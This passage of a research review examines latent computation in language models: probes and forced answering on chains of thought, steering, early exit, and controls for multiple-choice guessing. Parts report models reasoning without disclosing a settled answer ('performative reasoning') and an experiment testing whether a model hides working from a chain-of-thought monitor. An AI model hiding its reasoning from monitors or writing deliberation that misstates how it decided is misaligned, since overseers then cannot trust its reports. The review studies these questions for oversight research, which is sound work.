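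This shows that filler can help a model with a second task that doesn't appear in the text before the answer. But the second task was very easy. A product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit, so the model didn't need to work out the product first. Filler didn't significantly improve Opus 4.5's performance on two harder rules, which depended on the remainder after dividing by 3 or 7. The instruction was also in the prompt, where any monitor could have read it.

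The amount of reasoning a model can do this way still appears limited. Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through text. Reading the chain of thought can therefore remain useful for tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, but a model may have done a short calculation even when the block is empty or looks innocent.

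Reading activations could fill part of that gap, and the decoding procedure is simple enough to apply to many examples. However, outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, because they have no access to the activations. The models that Brauer and colleagues studied were also not trained to hide their calculations, and it is unknown whether the procedure would work on a model that was.

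A little evidence suggests that models don't easily learn to hide working for one question in their reasoning about another. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two questions at a time and rewarded it for correct answers to the second, while a monitor penalised any sign of the second question in its reasoning about the first. The model wrote empty reasoning about the first question and still got 96.5% of the second questions right. Replacing the empty reasoning with one random token made no difference, so it contained no hidden working. But these were school word problems from GSM8K, and the model could also reason openly about the second question, so it had little need to hide anything.

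## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

On easy questions, the answer is often settled before the reasoning is written. When a large reasoning model answers a multiple-choice question that mainly tests recall, researchers can usually read its final choice from the activations near the start of the chain of thought. If they stop the reasoning there, the model tends to make the same choice. On hard science questions and logic puzzles, the model mostly works out its answer as it writes. Even an answer that researchers can predict in advance may change during the reasoning.

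### Predictable, computed or unnecessary

Researchers make three claims about early answers, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose a model is asked whether the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to more than 50, and it writes some reasoning before it answers "yes".

The answer is predictable if a classifier can guess it from the model's activations before the model writes it. The classifier may succeed even if the model hasn't done any addition. If "yes" is the usual answer to questions that name a heavy metal, the classifier can guess "yes" from the word "tungsten" alone. To rule this out, researchers can check whether a classifier that sees only the text of the question is just as accurate.

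The network has computed the answer if it has already worked out the sum or the comparison and that result then determines the reply. Showing this requires an intervention such as activation patching.

The written reasoning is unnecessary if the model does just as well without it. Such a model doesn't have to compute the answer early, because it might do so only when it is made to answer. A model may also compute a wrong answer early and correct it while writing the reasoning, in which case it needed the reasoning even though it already had an answer.

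### Stopping the model after each sentence

Forced answering mainly tests whether the reasoning is necessary. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, researchers from Anthropic and Oxford applied it to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging only four sentences each. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, had the model answer, and recorded how often that answer matched its answer after the full chain.

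The table shows five of the eight sets. The last column is the area above the curve of the rate of matching answers plotted against the share of the reasoning kept. It is 0 if cutting the reasoning never changes the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area above the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
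| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On the three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two sentences of its reasoning.

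On LogiQA, reasoning changed answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Someone who compared only the two accuracy scores would think that the reasoning had no effect.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Larger models also changed their answers less often on addition problems, where they had to produce the number themselves, and every model changed its answers less often on easier sums.

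These tests cannot show when the model computed an answer. A model that gives the right answer after one sentence may have had it before that sentence, or may have worked it out only when the researchers asked for it. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the activations.

### Three ways to read unfinished reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined forced answering with probes on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

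At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to find out which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct. They did this in three ways:

- A probe read the activations of all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering closed the reasoning block and began an answer for the model to complete with a letter.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. Its instructions were to infer the first model's choice without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no sign of a choice.

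A linear probe, which reads one token at a time, identified R1's final choice on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time, little better than guessing. An attention probe, which combines activations across tokens using learned weights, was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. Information about the answer therefore seems to be concentrated at particular tokens rather than repeated at every one.

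On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved at similar rates. To measure the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divided the reasoning into steps of 5% and compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose:

gap = average of |Δprobe − Δreader|,

where Δ is the slope of the smoothed accuracy curve. They also calculated the gap with forced answering in place of the probe.

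| Model and questions | Probe and text reader | Forced answer and text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A large gap means the text gradually reveals a choice that was readable in the activations much earlier. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning: the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing what looks like deliberation without disclosing it. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times.

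The contrast between the two sets of questions is very clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond was about half its gap on MMLU-Redux. The measure also compares only slopes, so a probe that stayed ahead of the text reader by a constant amount would give a gap of zero. R1's gap of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean its activations held no early information. At the start of R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answer or both already matched the final choice on about 60% of questions.

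"Performative" may also be too strong a word. The prompt told the models to analyse each question step by step, which accounts for some of the surplus text. An early answer may also be provisional. When R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python, the probe predicted the option that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. Stopping R1 at that point would have given the wrong answer. At step 38, R1 noted that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

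R1's expressions of doubt seem to be partly genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence in R1's answer started at 90% or more and never fell below that. R1 still wrote reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals in these responses, but about half as often as in the rest (0.020 per step against 0.045). These remarks didn't consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's reading.

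As the earlier experiments would suggest, the probe could generally read the final choice earlier in larger models of the R1 family on MMLU-Redux. For the version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Results were similar for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the probe did much better on the full R1. The smaller versions are distilled Qwen models, though, so they differ from the full R1 in more than size.

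### Probes before the first word of reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's answer before it had written any reasoning. They used five ordinary chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four tasks, each with two possible answers. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activation at the final colon.

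Their probe is a direction in activation space, the difference between two averages:

w = (mean activation before "yes" answers) − (mean activation before "no" answers).

The more closely a new activation points along w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The researchers scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The last column of the table is the gain in accuracy from written reasoning, averaged over the five models.

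| Task | AUC before reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Does this follow from the stated order of objects? | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues point out that answers were generally harder to predict where reasoning helped more. The sports questions were an exception, because their answers were much easier to predict than those to the logic puzzles, yet reasoning helped almost as much. An AUC of 0.9 still means that one pair in ten is in the wrong order, so reasoning could still correct many answers. A high AUC before the reasoning therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is unnecessary.

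The researchers also took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. For 18 of the 20 combinations, the answer changed in 20% of cases or fewer. They then replaced the reasoning with a similar text that pointed to the wrong answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed the answer in more than half the cases for every model, even though these answers were almost perfectly predictable and rarely needed the reasoning.

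### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. At one layer and every position after the prompt, they replaced the activation x with

x + αw,

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This often reversed answers that had been correct. A push of the same size in a random direction at right angles to w reversed fewer, and its effect generally levelled off at around half the answers, as one would expect if the model had begun to guess.

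The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. On a sports question, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion did not follow from it. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then answered that this was implausible.

Cox and colleagues see such coherent errors as a sign that steering did not simply damage the model. But a language model classified a sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, and in 108 of them it found that the reasoning both contained a false premise and failed to support its conclusion. Damage therefore probably explains a good part of the effect. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". The experiment shows that w can influence the answer, but not that the model had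 already settled on an answer at the colon.

The results also carried over poorly to GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models rely more on what they write.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report stronger early signals in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to choose between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. The researchers trained linear probes to predict this choice from the activation just before the first reasoning token, and tested them on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The AUC was above 0.90 for all four pairs of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three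 of them.

The decision became harder to read about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but was almost perfectly readable by the end. The first and last readings agreed more than 80% of the time. When they disagreed, the decision may have changed during the reasoning, or the first reading may have been wrong.

The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision, in tests of 100 examples each.

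| Model and benchmark | Call prevented | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning on | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning on | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, reasoning on | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, reasoning on | 58% | 79% |

Steering with similar strength along an unrelated direction reversed none of the decisions, so the effect was specific to this direction. When steering caused a tool call, the model often made up a justification. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

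Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that these models can encode a choice before they deliberate, and that some of the deliberation may not affect that choice. However, steering worked considerably better in Qwen3-4B with reasoning on than with it off. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, steering should have worked about as well without it. The difference suggests that part of steering's effect passed through the written reasoning.

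The high AUC is also hard to interpret because the researchers describe no comparison with a classifier that sees only the prompt. Some prompts may list no tools, which makes a call impossible. The BFCL test also combines a collection of requests that the tools can handle with a collection of requests they cannot. A probe could score well by detecting which collection a prompt came from, even if the model had not yet decided whether to call a tool.

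### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) found little sign of an early decision. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation, reasoned about whether an assistant should speak or stay silent, and then gave its decision. The researchers trained linear probes to predict that decision at several points and compared them with a classifier trained only on the words of the prompt.

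| What the classifier could read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Before the reasoning began, the model's decision was hardly easier to predict from the activations than from the words alone, and the same was true three-quarters of the way through. The final score of 0.976 is less informative, because the model may have written its decision down by then. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that copy's decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the words alone. Linear probes can therefore detect a decision at the end of the prompt when there is a clear one.

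Before the reasoning model began to write, a probe could also identify which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. Its balanced accuracy was 51%, compared with 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels, but fell to 34% by the end of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model identifies the situation at once and uses the reasoning to work out how to respond.

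Their main result comes from three-line reconstructed conversations, which they grouped by kind. When they mixed the kinds, the early signal looked stronger because the probe could pick up differences between the conversations' sources. Full-length conversations showed a modest early signal beyond what was in the text. A linear probe at one position could also miss a decision spread over several tokens. The experiments on R1 suggest this, although they used a single probe for all positions, which is a harder test.

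The two results on decisions can both be right, because it may be obvious from the prompt whether a listed tool fits a request, while judging when to interrupt a conversation is harder. Until someone measures how well the prompt alone predicts the tool calls, it is unclear how much of the AUC above 0.90 reflects a decision by the model.

Mendi and Bent also found a problem with tests that remove reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short changed many of the decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so a changed decision doesn't by itself show that the content mattered. Without normal reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to default to speaking almost every time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the original ones than the filler did, so the content had a modest effect.

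### What early exit saves

If the answer is readable before the reasoning ends, developers can stop there and save tokens. Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning once their probe's confidence reached a set threshold, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. They report saving up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The saving depends on the threshold. A 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens, and an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

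Savings of this size need not involve hidden computation, because reasoning models often write down their answer and then continue to check it. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, built a method that stops the reasoning early in such cases. They used a language model to find where each chain of thought first reached the final answer, then trained a small classifier to predict, at each token, whether the model had passed that point. The system ends the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

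The method shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 and Ministral models by 14% to 55% on average, depending on the benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, it cut the average waiting time on a sample of MATH-500 problems from 33 to 14 seconds. When Nagle and colleagues forced answers at different points in the reasoning, accuracy stayed level after the answer first appeared. The model had already written down what it needed by then, so the rest of the text was unnecessary.

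A successful early exit is therefore evidence of latent computation only if the answer does not follow from the reasoning written before the exit. The text reader in the R1 experiment helps check this. On MMLU-Redux, the choice could often be read from the activations before it could be read from the text. Many other studies of early exit report only accuracy and tokens saved.

### A quarter of the reasoning is not an empty block

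Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 and added a sentence stating that the model had enough information to answer. They then counted how many of its originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Share of the reasoning kept | Originally correct answers still correct |
|---|---|
| 75% | Over 90% |
| 50% | About three-quarters |
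| 25% | Nearly half |

Han and colleagues conclude that models gather most of the information they need early on. This is a reasonable argument for shorter reasoning, but it is weak evidence about answers given with no reasoning at all. The full chains averaged about 2,391 tokens, so a quarter of one is roughly 600. The worked solution to the AIME problem in the NoThinking experiment took 373. In many of the cases where the answer survived the cut, the model could have finished the whole calculation in the part of the chain that remained.

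Those 600 tokens also allow a far longer chain of dependent steps than an immediate answer does. One cannot extrapolate from the table to accuracy at 0%, because the problems still answered correctly after the largest cuts are the ones that need the least writing.

*The Zero-Step Thinking* reports that accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 78.0% when the same 7B model was given a dummy reasoning block. This drop is smaller than the one from keeping a quarter of the reasoning, probably because the model could still work through the problem in its reply, which averaged 781 tokens, whereas Han and colleagues added a sentence to prompt an immediate answer. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 19.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

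The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.6% on GPQA-Diamond with the dummy block and 62.1% without it. But it also wrote almost as much, averaging 6,576 tokens with the block and 6,690 without it, and the researchers suspect that it restarted its reasoning. Ma and colleagues had obtained much shorter replies from the same model with the same kind of block, so the block's effect may depend on details of the set-up.

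*The Zero-Step Thinking* mainly tests whether a system can predict, before any reasoning, which questions need it. The paper takes six early-exit methods, which were designed to stop reasoning partway through, and applies them before the first step. This is harder because these methods can normally use a partial solution or a trial answer, while at step zero they have only the question and a dummy sentence that is the same for every question.

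One method uses a separate model to judge whether the reasoning so far is sufficient, and it never stopped the reasoning early. Another prompts the model to rate its own confidence. On GPQA-Diamond, this led the 7B model to skip reasoning on 54.5% of questions, and accuracy fell from 47.5% to 29.3%. Methods that use internal signals, such as activations or the probabilities of a trial answer, generally did better but were unstable. On the 7B model, even the best of them sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

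These results are compatible with the success of probes that predict answers well before the reasoning starts. A probe succeeds if it identifies the answer the model will give after reasoning, even if that answer is wrong. Deciding whether to leave the block empty requires predicting whether the answer would be right without the reasoning, and the signals available at that point are much less reliable for that.

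## How far can the answer format and surface cues explain correct answers?

Guessing and clues in the options can explain a large share of correct immediate answers on multiple-choice tests. They explain very little when the model has to produce an exact number or name, though it may then rely on a learned pattern that works for only some problems. An unfamiliar format can also lower a score, so a wrong immediate answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

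### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4.

A model that scores 40% on such a test knows only 20% of the answers. It guesses on the other 80%, and a quarter of those guesses are right, which adds the other 20 points. For a test with n options, the share of answers it knows is

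k = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

| Format | Score of a model that knows 20% | Share known by a model that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 60% | 20% |
| Four options | 40% | 47% |
| Ten options | 28% | 56% |
| Free answer | About 20% | About 60% |

The correction can remove an apparent difference between formats. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B scored 69.6% on the yes/no form of the rewritten questions in *Thinking Inertia* and 40.4% on the open form, but the corrected yes/no score is 39%.

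*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula with questions about which of several recipes would train a neural network best. The number of options ranged from two to ten, and the formula fitted the accuracy of all four models well (R² of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit also included a one-option test, on which every model scores 100% by definition.

A good fit doesn't show that models either know an answer or guess blindly. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and then picks at random between the other two, scores 50% on average. Under the formula, a third of its answers count as known, although it can't narrow any question to one option.

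*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a stricter scoring rule, CircularEval, which gives credit only if the model finds the right answer under every rotation of the options. This lowers the chance of guessing the answer to a four-option question from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256. It also denies credit to a model that always picks A, because the right answer moves, but not to one that recognises the right option by its wording.

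### Answering without seeing the question

Researchers hide the question to test how well models can answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open-weight models this way on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did significantly better than if they had always picked the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5% without the question on HellaSwag, a text-completion test with four options. This makes it much less impressive that a different model scored 71% on HellaSwag without reasoning in the early forced-answering experiments.

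Balepur and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised which letter was correct. Given the question with four identical or empty options, the models did little or no better than the baseline. Judging each option separately as true or false didn't fully explain the scores either, so the models seemed to compare the options with one another.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, a follow-up with twelve newer models, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) compared immediate answers with answers after written reasoning. The table shows accuracy on ARC (a set of school science questions) and MMLU with the question hidden. Chance is about 25%.

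| Model | ARC, immediate | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, immediate | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

Models can evidently use most of the clues without writing anything, so forcing an immediate answer does not rule out clues as the explanation for correct answers. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R had similar scores with and without the question when they answered immediately. Those scores are therefore almost no evidence that the models had worked out the answers. The gap between scores with and without the question was noticeably wider when the models reasoned in writing first.

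For immediate answers, the fairest baseline is the same model's immediate score with the question hidden. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test and 46% when it sees only the options. Correcting for random guessing gives an estimate that the model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing, but using 46% as the baseline lowers that estimate to 44%. The lower estimate may be too low, because a model that could answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is shown.

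Answering without the question can also take some reasoning. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, a model wrote that the question was probably about renewable resources and chose trees. When models guessed the hidden question on ARC before answering, their guess matched the real question for 83% of correct answers and 9% of incorrect ones. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore flags a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options while inferring a different question from the original. However, this evidence comes from written reasoning, and the same models may choose differently when they answer immediately.

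### Why more options can make things worse

Adding answer options makes random guessing less successful but can introduce new clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. The last column includes the correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
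|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |

MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU questions, and these seem easier to tell apart from the right answers. The figures show how much information the options contain, but not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

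### A judges' exam with the questions hidden

The newest of these experiments uses the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first phrase appears in the law, so someone who knows the law might choose it without seeing the question.

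In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to remove questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each of 11,990 questions, in eight random orders, and dropped the questions it answered correctly five or more times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored only 20.4% without the question, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, so filtering a test with one model does not stop a stronger model from answering many questions from the options alone.

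GPT-5.6 always reasons before it answers, so its score does not measure immediate answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which replied in about four tokens, scored 32.0%. On a sample of 400 questions, Sonnet scored 34.3% without seeing the question and 38.8% when also told to reason step by step, a difference that could be due to chance. With the question visible, the same instruction clearly improved its score, from 73.8% to 80.5%.

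A model that favors certain letters can score above chance without using clues in the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, above the 25% expected by chance, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov calculated the score expected from letter preference alone by multiplying how often the model picked each letter by how often that letter was correct, then adding the results. This gives 28.7% for Llama, almost its whole score. It gives 23.8% for Sonnet, whose remaining eight points or so came from the content of the options.

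Another way to control for a model's preference for certain letters is to put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If the model's answers don't depend on what the options say, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers one letter. Sonnet's added up to 143%, and GPT-5.6's to 201%. Sonnet scored 12.2% when the right answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, so testing a single ordering could have understated or overstated how much its answers depended on what the options said.

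Memory of the published exam does not seem to explain the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced a hidden wrong option nearly word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions without seeing them.

Whether the options give clues to the answer depends on how the examiners write them. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. Without seeing the question, Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% on these options, no better than guessing.

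### The same questions with and without options

Even when the options contain no clues, they can help a model that has the question, because it can check its result against them. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this by giving models the same questions with and without options. If A is accuracy with n options and F is accuracy on free answers, their measure is

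E = (A − 1/n) − F × (n − 1)/n.

E is the model's multiple-choice score minus the score it would get by answering the questions it can answer without options and guessing on the rest. For example, a model that scores 40% without options should score 55% with four options. If it scores 70%, E is 15 points.

In tests of 27 models, large models that saw the options before reasoning tended to score much higher than they did on free-answer questions. When models saw the options only after reasoning, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-answer ability. The advantage of seeing the options first should be smaller when models answer immediately, because they can't try each option in writing, but the experiments all involved written reasoning and so didn't test this.

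A model can also get similar scores in two formats while answering different problems correctly. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest MATH problems, both with free answers and by having it judge each option separately as true or false. It scored about 52% with free answers and 50% with true/false judgments, but often on different problems. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, true/false correctness agreed with free-answer correctness at 0.43. Ordinary multiple choice agreed at only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it could not solve without options.

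### A shortcut in trained arithmetic

Removing the answer options from a question removes any clues they contain, but a model can still take shortcuts in the calculation. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The model had to give the final value immediately. All results were taken modulo 23, which kept every number to a single token.

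When each training problem listed its steps in order, the model learned to calculate them one by one. Its training problems had at most five steps, and it solved every new problem within that limit, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Activation patching showed that intermediate results formed at the end of each step and passed to the next step in higher layers. When the researchers prevented each position from attending to the previous step, accuracy collapsed.

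They then trained a model on problems with the steps in shuffled order. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%, even when the test problems listed the steps in order. Most errors involved variables being subtracted, such as a in b = 3 − a. The table shows its accuracy on problems with the steps in order.

| Variables subtracted | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
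| None | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| One | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| Two | 35% | 8% | 4% |

The model probably added up the numbers with the signs they had in the problem. In the example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct answer, 9, without working out a or b. If b is 3 − a instead, the problem subtracts all of a, so the signs of 6 and 2 have to change and this method fails. The correct answer is then −1, or 22 as a remainder. About 32% of the five-step problems subtract no variable, so this method alone accounts for most of the model's overall score.

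Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They told the models to answer directly and discarded replies with written steps. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, regardless of the order of the steps. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

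This is good evidence that GPT-4o often did not follow the intended steps, but the researchers could not confirm which method it used because they did not examine the large models' activations. Adding up signed numbers is also latent computation, since it gives correct answers to sums that were not in the model's training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these models only retrieve memorized answers.

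The shortcut is also unlikely to explain the best results on generated arithmetic. The expression worked through earlier subtracts an intermediate result twice and includes multiplication and division, so adding up signed numbers would fail. Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost half of such expressions immediately. Brauer and colleagues found the middle variable in DeepSeek V3's activations for 95% of its correct answers to systems of equations.

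### When the format hides ability

Some models fail because the prompt is unfamiliar or provides too little help. Testing Opus 4.5 on sums of two facts without worked examples or repeats would have underestimated it by 20 points (64.7%, against 84.7% with repeats). Claude Sonnet 4 gained a similar amount from repeats, and with them it scored higher without worked examples than with ten, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. In *ArchitectureIQ*, however, Claude Opus 5 scored 70% with or without ten worked examples.

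A format can also reduce accuracy. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%. For invalid replies alone to explain that drop, about 40% of the model's replies with filler would have to be invalid. Reporting invalid replies separately from wrong answers would show whether they do explain it.

Exact scoring also hides partial success, because it treats an answer that is off by 2 the same as a random number. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six facts immediately, with filler, about 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, although the median total was 288. A low score on immediate answers is therefore a lower bound on what a model can compute, and a better prompt may raise it.

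### Which control tests which explanation

Each control in the table tests one explanation and leaves the others open, so a strong experiment combines several.

| Possible explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Require a free answer, or correct for chance | Little accuracy remains |
| A common answer | Compare with always giving the most common answer | The two scores are similar |
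| A preference for one letter | Put the right answer in each position in turn | The accuracies add up to about 100% |
| Clues in the options | Hide the question | Accuracy stays well above chance |
| Checking or eliminating options | Replace the right option with "none of the above" in some questions | Accuracy falls on those questions |
| A remembered answer | Change the numbers, or generate new problems | Accuracy falls on the new versions |
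| An association between subject and answer | Use pairs that never appear together in training data | Accuracy falls on those pairs |
| Adding up signed numbers | Subtract a variable instead of a number | Accuracy falls at the same number of steps |
| Written working elsewhere | Start the answer for the model and grade only its first answer | Accuracy falls |
| Filler acting as a cue | Promise filler without adding it, or put it before the question | The gain remains |
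| An unfamiliar format hiding ability | Add worked examples or repeats, and count invalid replies separately | Accuracy rises, or many failures turn out to be invalid replies |
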